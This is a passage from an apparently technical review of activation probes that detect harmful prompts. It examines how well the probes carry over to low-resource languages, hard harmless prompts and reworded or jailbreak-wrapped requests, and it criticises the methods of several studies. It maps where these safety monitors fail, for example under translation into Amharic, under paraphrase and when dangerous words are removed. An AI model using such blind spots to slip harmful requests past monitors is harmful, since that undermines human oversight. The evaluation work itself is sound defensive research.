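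The comparison wasn't quite even, because the winning classifier used ten directions and the control used one. Ten random directions, fitted in the same way, would have been a fairer control. Scores vary a lot by model. Averaged over sample sizes from 0 to 64 examples per class, the ten-direction classifier had an F1 of 0.90 for Gemma, 0.82 for Qwen and 0.72 for Llama. If the F1 treats harmful prompts as the positive class, as is usual, Llama's average is barely above the score for flagging every prompt.

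Aziz and colleagues then used the classifier to change the models' behaviour. When it labelled a prompt harmful, they added the harmfulness direction to the activations, and when it labelled a prompt harmless, they removed the direction. They measured success by selectivity, the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless requests refused. In low-resource languages it changed as follows:

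| Model | No intervention | Classifier fitted on high-resource languages only | With 32 harmful and 32 harmless target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Llama, the classifier made results worse until it had target-language examples. Those examples changed more than the threshold, because the researchers also included them when refitting the weights on the ten directions. The experiment with a single fixed direction gives cleaner evidence of a threshold shift.

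The models still answered some harmful prompts that the classifier had labelled correctly. In Amharic, the classifier labelled 83.6% of harmful prompts as harmful for Qwen, but Qwen still answered 52.1% of all harmful prompts after the researchers added the direction. Correctly labelled prompts accounted for two-thirds of Qwen's remaining failures across the low-resource languages, compared with 6% of Gemma's. So Qwen's activations often carried the signal, but strengthening it did not reliably produce a refusal.

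### Ten source languages and no word-based baseline

Aziz and colleagues did not test a probe trained only on English. This matters because averaging over languages tends to cancel what is specific to each one. Suppose the harmful–harmless difference in language ℓ is d = s + e, where s is shared by all languages and e is specific to ℓ. Averaging ten such differences keeps all of s. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions and have similar lengths, their average is only 1/√10, or about a third, as long as a single one. A direction from English alone keeps its specific part at full size. The study found some evidence of this effect. In Qwen and Gemma, though not in Llama, removing the pooled direction reduced refusals in high-resource languages more than removing an English direction did.

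Training on English alone may still be enough when the harmless prompts are easy to tell from harmful ones. Balani and Panda trained their probe only on English and tested it on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts in nine languages. Its lowest AUROC was 0.977 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.912 for Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, both in Amharic. The training data included the English originals of the test prompts, which could have inflated these numbers.

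Easy negatives are a bigger concern, because a direction that responds only to dangerous topics could also do well on PolyRefuse. Balani and Panda found that transfer to low-resource languages gets much worse when the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones.

Aziz and colleagues also tested harmful prompts from MultiJail, which native speakers translated, and IndoSafety, which has prompts in Indonesian and related languages, many of them about local religious or political sensitivities. The best classifiers for Gemma reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 0.933 on MultiJail and 0.902 on IndoSafety. For Llama, the best IndoSafety result was 0.713. Most of the errors were on requests involving privacy leaks or misleading information, which have fewer alarming words than requests about weapons. These results show that the direction also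 works on prompts other than machine-translated AdvBench ones. However, the harmless prompts still came from PolyRefuse, so the results give little information about false alarms on harder harmless prompts.

The study compares its classifier with a random direction and with other activation-based methods, but not with a text-only classifier. A frozen text-only classifier would add little here, because even if it learned its words from the same ten languages, it would score about 0.5 in Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Sinhala, whose scripts none of the ten uses.

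A word-based classifier retrained in each language would be more informative, and it would take little extra work because the dataset already includes 260 harmful and 200 harmless training prompts per language. If that classifier scored 0.98 in Khmer, it would show that AdvBench and Alpaca are still easy to tell apart by vocabulary after translation, so the test set is a weak test of whether anything tracks harm. The frozen direction could then have relied on the difference in topic that the vocabulary reflects.

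### A more pessimistic result from four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a very different conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They used Google Translate to translate Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second, localised version of each prompt to match how people in that community speak. The localised version was meant to test whether models miss harm expressed in culturally familiar language.

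The researchers ran the prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, and read the final token at layer 16. They calculated a harmfulness direction, r, from English prompts and the corresponding difference, d, for each African language. They then compared d with r in two ways. Cosine similarity measures only the angle between the two, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. The other measure, the retained component, also takes length into account:

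retained component = 100 × (r·d) / (r·r)

With r as the probe, r·d is the gap between the average scores of harmful and safe prompts in the African language, and r·r is the corresponding gap in English. A retained component of 10% therefore means the gap in the African language is a tenth as wide as in English.

The retained component was below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, with a cosine of 0.46 and a retained component of 27%. For the literal translations, the retained component was negative in six of the twelve combinations, meaning that harmful prompts scored lower on average than safe ones. Oppong and colleagues concluded that safety training in English mostly does not carry over to these languages, and that there is strong evidence against a single representation of harm common to all languages.

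AUROC depends on how widely the scores spread around each average, as well as on the retained component. If scores followed bell curves with the same spread in every language, and the English averages were four standard deviations apart, the English AUROC would be about 0.998. The highest retained component, 27% for Swahili in Llama, would give an AUROC of 0.78, and the next highest, 8.6%, would give 0.60. These AUROCs are hypothetical, but they suggest that Swahili in Llama might transfer fairly well and that most of the other combinations in this study would transfer badly.

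Oppong and colleagues also trained a logistic regression probe on English. It separated safe and unsafe English prompts almost perfectly, but for the African languages they reported only its average confidence that harmful prompts were unsafe. Low average confidence can mean that the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above safe ones, or only that its scores have shifted relative to the threshold. Distinguishing the two requires its scores on safe prompts. In Mistral, the probe's confidence on Swahili was fairly high even though the cosine was negative.

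Both studies used the same versions of Llama and Qwen, and both covered Swahili and Amharic, so the disagreement probably comes from the design:

| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the direction | Ten high-resource languages | English |
| Harmful prompts | Machine-translated instructions, mostly direct requests for harm | Questions a model should decline, corrected by native speakers |
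| Harmless prompts | The same Alpaca prompts, translated into every language | Prompts from different datasets, depending on the language |
| Layer | Chosen for each model by its effect on refusal | 16 in every model |
| Main measure | AUROC | Cosine similarity and retained component |

The harmless prompts could account for much of it. Oppong and colleagues took safe English prompts from a prompt-safety dataset, safe Twi from a collection of English–Twi translations, and the rest from multilingual instruction datasets. Each difference vector therefore mixes harm with whatever else separates Do-Not-Answer questions from that dataset, such as topic, format or length. Suppose harm adds the same vector of length 1 in English and Twi, and the dataset differences add vectors of length 3 at right angles to it and to each other. Then r·d = 1 and r·r = 1 + 9 = 10, so the cosine and the retained component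 are both 10%, as low as most of the published figures, even though the direction of harm is the same in both languages. If the dataset differences pointed in opposite directions, both results would be negative.

A control language would have helped check this. Oppong and colleagues write that no suitable one exists for models of this size, since it would need moderate resources and reliable refusals. But Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with only 9.1% of harmful requests in Polish. If Polish had also shown a retained component below 10% in the same pipeline, the low values for the African languages would have meant much less.

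The same problem affects the comparison of literal and localised prompts. The two difference vectors had cosines of 0.95 to 0.996, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the models encode the concepts without connecting them to refusal. However, both vectors subtract the same average over safe prompts, so a large difference between the datasets would make them look alike regardless of how well the model understood either version. Some localised prompts also hardly differ from the literal ones. In one Swahili pair, the visible change is the word for "fake", from *bandia* to *feki*. Localised prompts had a lower retained component than literal ones in ten of the twelve combinations, but the difference was at most about three percentage points.

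The models also had trouble understanding some of the prompts. Qwen replied to a Twi prompt in French, saying the prompt appeared to be in Wolof, and replied to an Amharic prompt in Chinese. Native speakers said Mistral's Amharic output did not consist of real words. Some of the low values may therefore reflect poor comprehension. Oppong and colleagues also acknowledge that how tokenizers split Amharic may have distorted their measurements.

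The pessimistic conclusion is plausible for Twi and Hausa, which Aziz and colleagues didn't cover, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The study has better translations than PolyRefuse and covers a kind of harm that AdvBench mostly leaves out. But Do-Not-Answer includes requests for antidepressants and for advice on suing a competitor, which a model might decline for reasons other than danger. An English direction learned from this mixture may be less consistent even before it is tested on translations.

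### A probe for high-stakes conversations, tested in Indonesian

Ivan Wiryadi ran a smaller test that was closer to the standard design, translating only the evaluation prompts. He did it in January 2026 during a five-week project sprint run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety. BlueDot named it an outstanding submission, but it is a short student project and not a peer-reviewed paper.

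McKenzie and colleagues trained the linear probes to detect high-stakes interactions, roughly those in which a bad answer could have serious consequences. High-stakes requests aren't always harmful, such as a nurse's question about a drug dose, and a harmful request, such as one for a cruel joke, may have little at stake. Wiryadi translated the evaluation datasets into Indonesian and ran the probes on them without retraining.

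| Model | Layer | Mean AUROC, original | Mean AUROC, Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 0.9046 | 0.8957 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 0.8972 | 0.8873 |

The AUROC fell by about 0.01 in both models. That is good evidence that these probes use something other than English vocabulary, since few of the words in their training data would appear in Indonesian text. Harmfulness probes would need a separate test, as would languages like Amharic, which have far less text online than Indonesian. The averages could also hide larger drops on individual benchmarks.

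Wiryadi then used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that were more common in the prompts the probe got wrong. In Llama, some features loosely related to technical infrastructure and finance were 10–15% more common among the errors. The method found nothing useful in Gemma. Translation lowered the performance of these probes much less than the move from their synthetic training conversations to more natural benchmarks, which lowered it by 6–13%.

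## How the harmless comparison prompts change the result

Most of the translation tests described so far used easy negatives, mainly everyday instructions from Alpaca. *Hard negatives* are harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. Replacing easy negatives with hard ones lowers a probe's AUROC in English and lowers it almost to chance in Amharic.

### Why a topic detector passes the translation test

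Suppose a probe responds only to a prompt's subject. It gives one high score to every prompt about a dangerous subject and one low score to everything else. All the harmful prompts concern dangerous subjects, and so does a share p of the harmless ones. A harmful prompt then outranks a harmless prompt on an ordinary subject and ties with a harmless prompt on a dangerous one, so

AUROC = (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.5 = 1 − p/2

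With Alpaca prompts, p is close to zero and this probe scores nearly 1.0. If every harmless prompt concerned a dangerous subject, it would score 0.5. Translation changes neither score as long as the model can still recognise the subject, because a question about baking is still about baking in Amharic. The probe therefore keeps its near-perfect score on the Alpaca comparison without detecting what the user is asking for.

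Translation also tends to preserve phrasing and length, so a command in English usually becomes a command in Swahili and a short prompt usually stays short. Among the AdvBench and Alpaca prompts that Balani and Panda used, shorter prompts were more likely to be harmful.

### Harder harmless prompts in English

Tsatsos ran the most direct comparison of easy and hard negatives, using English prompts. He trained his probes on XSTest, which has ten types of safe prompts with 25 prompts each. Some use words with two meanings or figurative language, while others ask for definitions, discuss historical events or ask for private details of fictional characters. The safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, so training discouraged the probes from relying on those words.

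He then tested the probes, without refitting, on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse too much. He used 655 prompts that the benchmark's moderation process judged toxic and 1,319 that sound harmful but were judged safe, and he added 500 Alpaca instructions. The text baseline in the table is his character-sequence classifier, trained on the same XSTest prompts.

| Base model | XSTest: probe | XSTest: margin over text | OR-Bench: probe | OR-Bench: margin over text | Toxic prompts flagged | Safe but alarming prompts flagged |
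|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.15 | 0.747 | 0.11 | 67% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.18 | 0.669 | 0.03 | 59% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.17 | 0.702 | 0.06 | 70% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.20 | 0.840 | 0.20 | 81% | 29% |

On XSTest the probes beat the text classifier in every held-out group of prompts, for all four models. On OR-Bench the text classifier's AUROC fell by 0.09, to 0.640, and the probes' AUROC fell by between 0.09 and 0.24. For Llama, the confidence intervals of the probe and the text classifier overlap. When Tsatsos paired the same toxic prompts with the Alpaca instructions, every probe had an AUROC between 0.944 and 0.998. Only the harmless prompts differ between those two tests, so they account for the whole gap.

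At a cut-off of zero, the probes flagged at most 3% of the Alpaca instructions but 29% to 42% of the safe prompts that sound harmful. Some of these false alarms may be labelling errors, since Tsatsos notes that OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation and not from an independent judgement of harm. The cut-off that catches 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because the toxic prompts scored lower overall. A new cut-off could fix this, but it would not raise the low AUROCs.

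### Matched pairs in "The Entanglement Wall"

Schwarz asked how a probe trained on easy negatives performs on hard ones. He computed a harmfulness direction for each of five models from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. As a check on unseen prompts, he used each direction to separate the remaining 320 AdvBench requests from the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and AUROC was between 0.996 and 0.999. XSTest's safe prompts are hard to distinguish from its own unsafe ones but were easy to distinguish from AdvBench's, so the difficulty of a harmless prompt depends on which harmful prompts it is compared with.

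His main test set, Twin-70, has 70 pairs. Both requests in a pair concern the same subject, and only one asks for something harmful. For example, one might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it after an attack. A language model drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled them. On these pairs the AUROC was 0.701 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.751 for Mistral 7B, 0.812 for Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.818 for Mistral Small 24B and 0.860 for Qwen 2.5 32B. (Balani and Panda quote a range of 0.590 to 0.690 for this experiment, which doesn't match the figures in his paper.)

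The cut-offs did worse than the rankings. Schwarz had set each cut-off to catch about 95% of harmful AdvBench requests. On Twin-70, they caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. Llama's probe blocked 69 of the 70 legitimate requests, although it had flagged none of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher than its partner 83% to 93% of the time. AUROC can be low despite this because it also compares requests across pairs. Suppose a harmful request about malware scores 9 and its legitimate partner scores 8, while a harmful request about fraud scores 5 and its legitimate partner scores 4. Both pairs are in the right order, but the legitimate malware request outranks the harmful fraud request, so the AUROC is 3/4. No single cut-off can catch both harmful requests without blocking the legitimate one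 about malware. In this example, the subject determines most of the score and harmfulness adds only one point. The probes on Twin-70 seem to behave somewhat like this. Even when Schwarz chose new cut-offs using other Twin-70 pairs, the average of the two error rates stayed between 23% and 33%.

Fitting the probe with logistic regression on the same 200 training prompts helped only partly. The Twin-70 AUROC rose to between 0.799 and 0.893. At its own cut-offs, this probe blocked 1% to 7% of the legitimate requests but caught only 43% to 67% of the harmful ones.

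The activations contained more information than these probes used. Classifiers trained on Twin-70 pairs and tested on other Twin-70 pairs reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on the three models, and 0.930 to 0.982 on two further sets of pairs. Poor transfer in English therefore didn't mean that the model failed to distinguish the requests. But the information wasn't unique to the activations, since word-count classifiers retrained on the pairs did nearly as well, and adding activation scores to a text-only model did not improve its predictions.

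The Twin pairs evidently have wording cues of their own, which is hard to avoid when a language model writes both halves. A second model checked the pairs and judged that the two requests shared a topic in 93% of its readings but were framed alike in only 72%. The test is strong evidence that a probe trained on easy negatives learns to detect danger in general, but weaker evidence about whether probes trained on harder data learn to detect what a request asks for.

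### Hard negatives in nine languages

Balani and Panda used hard negatives in their translation test. They built two conditions of 450 English prompts each and translated the prompts into nine languages with a small version of Meta's NLLB-200 translator. The easy condition compared 200 AdvBench requests with 250 Alpaca instructions. The hard condition compared XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts with its 250 safe ones. They ran the prompts through Qwen2.5-7B and Aya Expanse 8B and trained a separate English probe for each condition.

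The paper uses the 200 unsafe XSTest prompts as its harmful class but describes them as "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones". If that were true, both classes would be harmless and the result would be meaningless. But XSTest has exactly 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, so the mistake is almost certainly in the description, not the data.

The table gives the AUROC for each language. The chrF column shows translation quality on a scale from 0 to 100, computed on the hard-condition prompts.

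| Language | Resource tier | chrF | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | source | 100 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | high | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish | high | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin | high | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese | mid | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
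| Arabic | mid | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | mid | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | low | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | low | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | low | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy harmless prompts for comparison, the probe looks almost perfect in every language except Amharic on Aya. Switching to hard ones barely changes the French score but lowers the Amharic score on Qwen from 0.977 to 0.561, with a confidence interval that includes 0.5. On Qwen, the mean drop is 0.017 for high-resource languages, 0.042 for the middle tier and 0.276 for low-resource languages. On Aya, the corresponding drops are 0.008, 0.019 and 0.251.

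Most of this difference is between the low-resource languages and the rest, though Balani and Panda describe it as a gradient across tiers. On Qwen, Mandarin, in the high tier, loses about as much as Arabic, in the middle tier.

These differences would greatly change how many harmful requests a working detector catches. If the scores of harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves with the same spread, and the cut-off is set so that 5% of the hard negatives trigger a false alarm, Qwen's hard-condition AUROCs correspond to catching about 97% of harmful requests in French, 30% in Swahili and 8% in Amharic. The real curves may have other shapes, but no cut-off could make the Amharic probe useful on these prompts.

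### The translation-quality control

Poor translations could produce the same pattern, so Balani and Panda translated the XSTest prompts back into English with the same translator and compared them with the originals using chrF, which measures how many short character sequences two texts share. Across the nine languages, AUROC on Qwen tended to drop more when chrF was lower (a correlation of −0.75). Without Amharic, which has by far the lowest chrF, the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant.

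Their best argument is a comparison of languages with nearly equal chrF. Telugu (68.6), Arabic (67.7) and Vietnamese (67.6) have AUROC drops of 0.208, 0.039 and 0.019 on Qwen. Mandarin and Swahili also have similar chrF (62.4 and 61.9), but their AUROCs fall by 0.035 and 0.204. Differences in chrF therefore don't explain why the low-resource languages do worse.

They also calculated the correlation between resource tier and the drop after removing the part that chrF predicts. It was 0.695 on Qwen and 0.709 on Aya, with published p-values of 0.038 and 0.032. With nine languages and one control variable, this test has six degrees of freedom, but the published p-values correspond to seven. With six degrees of freedom, the p-values are about 0.056 and 0.049, so the Qwen result misses the usual 0.05 threshold and the Aya result barely meets it.

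More seriously, chrF can't detect the errors most likely to ruin XSTest. Many of its safe prompts depend on an English word having two meanings. "How can I kill a Python process?" is harmless because "kill" can mean stopping a program. Another language may use different verbs for stopping a program and ending a life, so the translator has to choose one.

If the translation of "How can I kill a Python process?" wrongly uses the verb for ending a life, translating it back to English will probably restore "kill" and match the original exactly. If it correctly uses the verb for stopping, the sentence may come back as "How can I stop a Python process?", which has a lower chrF. The score can therefore be highest when the translation has lost the meaning that makes the prompt safe.

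Prompts that rely on word meanings or figurative language make up 50 of the 250 safe prompts, or 20%. If translation made all 50 indistinguishable from harmful requests, the formula from the topic detector would give an otherwise perfect detector a score of 1 − 0.20/2 = 0.90, which is a rough limit on this effect. That could account for the whole drop in Hindi, but not for the drop to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu, which would require about 42% of the safe prompts to read as harmful, or the drop to 0.56 in Amharic, which would require 88%. Other translation errors could lower the scores further, especially in Amharic, and harmful prompts may also have lost their meaning.

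Resource tier isn't independent of translation quality either. Balani and Panda based their tiers on how much data NLLB-200 had for each language, and they translated with a distilled version of that model, so the low-tier languages are the ones their translator had the least data for. A tier effect that survives the chrF control could still come from translation errors that chrF doesn't detect. Having native speakers read and relabel the translated prompts would settle this. Computing a separate AUROC for each type of XSTest prompt would also settle it, with less work. If the drop came mainly from prompts with double meanings and figurative language, the translations would be the likely cause. An equally large drop on historical questions and definitions would suggest that the model is the cause.

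### Tokenization and resource tier

The other possible cause is the tokenizer. Balani and Panda measured the mean number of tokens per English word in each translation and found that languages with a higher ratio tended to have larger drops. The correlation was 0.59 on Qwen (not significant) and 0.72 on Aya (significant). If a model has to combine many tokens to recover each word, some of the signal might not reach the last token, where the probe reads.

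After controlling for both chrF and token count, the correlation between tier and the drop shrank to 0.28 on Qwen and 0.42 on Aya. The correlation between token count and the drop, after controlling for chrF and tier, was about 0.55 in both models. None of these four correlations was significant. If anything, token count predicts the drop slightly better than tier does, but there are too few languages to tell which is the better predictor.

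Token count alone doesn't explain the drops in AUROC. In Qwen, Hindi takes 5.34 tokens per English word and Amharic takes 5.16, yet Hindi's AUROC drops by 0.069 and Amharic's by 0.416. In Aya, Hindi takes only 3.93 tokens per word to Amharic's 8.06, which fits the tokenizer explanation better.

Resource tier and tokenization are hard to separate because both depend on how much text a language has. Separating them would take many more languages, including some with plenty of text but poor tokenization and others with little text but good tokenization. Balani and Panda propose another option, which is to change the tokenizer for one language and measure the drop again.

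### Whether the representation itself degrades

Balani and Panda conclude that the model's representation of harmfulness degrades in low-resource languages, in addition to any shift in the cut-off. A shifted cut-off can't explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on one, but a probe that transfers poorly could. The model might distinguish harmful from harmless Amharic prompts along another direction or at another layer, and an English-trained probe would miss that difference. A probe trained on the Amharic prompts would show how much information about harmfulness is there, but they didn't train one. Schwarz found this kind of transfer failure in English, where his transferred probes did poorly on pairs that probes trained on similar pairs separated almost perfectly.

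Besides the harmless prompts, the design changes the harmful ones, from AdvBench's commands to XSTest's questions. The layer with the best English result also changes. On Qwen, it was layer 13 of 28 for the easy prompts and layer 23 for the hard ones. On Aya, it was layer 3 of 32 for the easy prompts and layer 20 for the hard ones.

Models seem to share representations across languages most in their middle layers and less near the output, as Harrasse, Draye and colleagues found in small models. A probe chosen late in the network could therefore transfer badly to Amharic even if a middle layer distinguished the prompts well. French and Spanish kept AUROCs of 0.99 at the late layers, so late probes don't fail on every language, but low-resource languages may be more sensitive to the choice of a late layer. Balani and Panda extracted activations at every layer, so they could check this by reporting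 the hard-condition AUROC at each one.

Similarly, the probe may have picked up the decision to refuse instead of harmfulness, because it reads activations at the end of the formatted prompt. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so a probe for refusal would not have separated the two in Amharic.

Part of the pattern could also arise because the training set contains the English originals of the test prompts. This overlap hardly mattered on the easy prompts, where a general difference in topic was enough to separate harmful from harmless requests. On the hard prompts, the probe may have partly learned individual prompts, or families of prompts that share an alarming word. This would help in French if a French translation has activations close to those of its English original, but it would help very little in Amharic.

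There is some sign of this in the English result. Balani and Panda report an AUROC of 0.997 on XSTest from ordinary cross-validation, and they don't mention keeping related prompts together. Tsatsos did, and his probes trained on instruction-tuned models scored between 0.899 and 0.951. The comparison is loose because the studies used different models and token positions. Still, it suggests that, besides the Amharic results being hard to interpret, the stable French and Spanish results may be too optimistic.

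They also did not run a word-based classifier on the translations. Training one on the Amharic prompts would test whether the harmless prompts are still hard negatives after translation. In English, XSTest uses "kill" in both harmful and harmless prompts. If the translator consistently chose one verb for killing people and another for stopping processes, the verb alone would reveal the label. The Amharic test would then be easier than the English one, and the probe's failure more striking. If the retrained classifier also scored near 0.5, that would be weak evidence that the translations had blurred the two classes.

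### What the easy and hard results allow together

The disagreement with Aziz and colleagues is smaller than the two titles suggest. Their title calls low-resource failures "action failures, not representation failures", but in the paper they support a narrower claim, that a *complete* absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures. AUROCs of about 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu, far above chance, are consistent with this. The hard negatives undermine the stronger reading of the title, that the models represent harm as well in these languages as in English and only the cut-off needs to move.

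Both studies include Swahili and Amharic. In both languages, Qwen's activations separate translated AdvBench requests from everyday instructions. When the harmless prompts come from XSTest, a probe trained on English keeps some of its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones in Swahili, but almost none in Amharic. The simplest explanation is that the signal that transfers to Amharic mostly reflects dangerous subjects. But the translations could also be partly responsible. Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate, while Balani and Panda used a model with 600 million parameters, which is small for translation.

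The result also affects how to read the finding that a few labelled examples can repair the cut-off. Aziz and colleagues chose their new cut-offs using the same kind of harmless prompts as before, so an improved score could come from separating topics better. Balani and Panda rightly raise this concern, since even a weak signal can support a useful cut-off when the harmless prompts are easy to tell from harmful ones. The repair could still be useful in practice. If only 1% of harmless messages in Swahili concern dangerous subjects, a pure topic detector would have an AUROC of 0.995 on that traffic. Its false alarms would all come from that 1%, such as a nurse's question about overdoses or a shopkeeper's question about how a common fraud works.

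Neither group tested a harmfulness direction pooled over ten languages on hard negatives that native speakers had written or corrected. Pooling should cancel some of what is specific to English, so this direction might do better in Amharic than the English-only probe did. The test would also need harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones in Amharic itself, because a prompt built around an English double meaning would be odd in any other language.

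## Paraphrase, euphemism and missing trigger words

Translation into a distant language removes nearly every word that an English classifier has learned. Rewording a request in English removes only some of them, so a word-based classifier gets worse by degrees. The toy classifier from earlier, with weights of +2.0 for "steal", −1.5 for "wash" and +0.1 for "car" and b = −0.2, shows how:

| Prompt | Words with a weight | Score |
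|---|---|---|
| How can I steal a car? | steal, car | 1.9 |
| How could someone steal a vehicle? | steal | 1.8 |
| How can I take a car that isn't mine? | car | −0.1 |
| How can I clean a car? | car | −0.1 |

The second prompt still contains the one word that matters to the score, so its score hardly changes. The third doesn't contain that word and gets the same score as a harmless question.

A test set mixes these outcomes. Suppose a share k of the reworded harmful prompts still contain a heavily weighted word, no harmless prompt does, and all the other prompts tie. Then

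AUROC = k × 1 + (1 − k) × 0.5 = (1 + k)/2

The AUROC is 0.80 with k = 0.6 and 0.60 with k = 0.2. The word-based classifier's score therefore also measures how thorough the rewording was, and a probe's score has to be compared with the classifier's score.

Probe failures on reworded English requests are in one respect easier to interpret than failures on translated ones, because the model is less likely to have misunderstood the text. Euphemisms are an exception, since the model may not recognize what they mean.

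### Cleaned prompts and instructional patterns

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; final version in Findings of ACL 2026) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly learn the phrasing and vocabulary of their training prompts. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied refusal directions across languages.) Wang and Wei's group trained classifiers on last-layer activations at the last token in seven models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. When trained on one harmful and one harmless collection of prompts, the classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

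Accuracy then fell sharply on other harmful datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained on Alpaca and a set called ForbiddenQuestions, recognised 0.4% of AdvBench requests as harmful. It labelled 94.6% of Dolly, another set of everyday instructions, as harmless. AdvBench contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the detection rate at the original threshold, and a shift in the best threshold could explain part of the drop. The training data could explain more of it. Alpaca consists largely of commands and ForbiddenQuestions of questions, so the probe could have learned to tell commands from questions, and would then label AdvBench's requests, which are commands, as harmless.

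The first of the three main experiments compared the probes with naive Bayes classifiers, which score a prompt by how often each of its words or word sequences occurs in harmful and harmless training prompts. Naive Bayes accuracy ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and mostly exceeded 0.95, which shows that the benchmark was easy, but not that the probes were counting words. The published comparison covers only prompts from the training collections, so it doesn't show whether the naive Bayes classifiers would have failed in the same way on new collections.

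In the second experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o "clean" the harmful prompts by replacing dangerous terms with innocent ones while keeping the sentence structure. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Gemma-3-4b-it, trained with Alpaca as the harmless data, scored 99.0% on the AdvBench test but 24.4% on the cleaned AdvBench prompts.

Cleaning a prompt changes what it asks for, so the correct label changes from harmful to harmless. A score of 24.4% therefore means that the probe flagged about three-quarters of a set of cleaned prompts. The paper is confusing here because it says that a probe that understood harm should do much worse on the cleaned prompts. If "harmless" is the correct answer, as in the next experiment, such a probe would score near 100%. Across three models, four harmful collections and two harmless ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of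 the cleaned prompts. The dangerous words had been removed, so the probes could not have been relying only on them.

The third experiment tested what the probes were relying on instead. GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, keeping their harmless content. The share of AdvBench-derived prompts flagged fell from 75.6% to 17.3% on Gemma, from 79.4% to 4.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 73.6% to 0.2% on Qwen2.5-14B. Since the requests were harmless before and after, the probes' classifications depended heavily on phrasing, which the researchers call instructional patterns.

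They also ran the probes on XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words, and the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of them. But Schwarz's Llama probe flagged none of the same 250 prompts, although it did badly on his matched pairs. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) found that the way a probe combines scores from different tokens also affects how much it depends on isolated keywords.

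| Test | What changes | Is the meaning kept? | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned prompts | Dangerous terms become innocent ones | No | Harmful becomes harmless |
| Paraphrased cleaned prompts | Phrasing | Yes | Harmless throughout |
| XSTest safe prompts | Nothing; these are new prompts with alarming words | Does not apply | Harmless |
| Paraphrased harmful prompts (not among the experiments) | Phrasing | Yes | Harmful throughout |

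The last row is the actual transfer test. Without it, the recovery on paraphrased prompts is ambiguous, because a probe that classified everything in GPT-4o's prose style as harmless would also have scored close to 100% in the third experiment, yet it would have missed every paraphrased harmful request.

Changing the probe or the layer made little difference. When trained on Alpaca and a different harmful collection, BeaverTailsEval, the Gemma probe detected 24% of AdvBench requests from the first layer, 38% from the middle layer and 34% from the last. Small neural networks and base models (the versions before instruction training) did about as badly. But when the researchers asked the models whether a prompt was harmful, at least 96.5% of the answers were correct on AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly. They conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use that understanding.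 This is plausible, but these collections are easy, and asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have been a better check.

### A set of 2,248 reworded requests

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared probes with text classifiers on rewritten prompts, using 15 open models and 38 ways of turning their activations into a harm score. They chose rewordings that make a request look as if it belongs to the other class.

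| Part of the set | Label | Prompts | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rewording | Harmful | 662 | Question form, slang, technical terms, dialect, misspelling |
| Persuasion framing | Harmful | 750 | An argument that makes the request seem legitimate |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | Harmful | 300 | Cover text of the kind used to get around safety training |
| Jailbreak-style wrapping | Harmless | 300 | The same kind of cover text |
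| Alarming wording | Harmless | 236 | One or two words of an Alpaca instruction made to sound violent or criminal |

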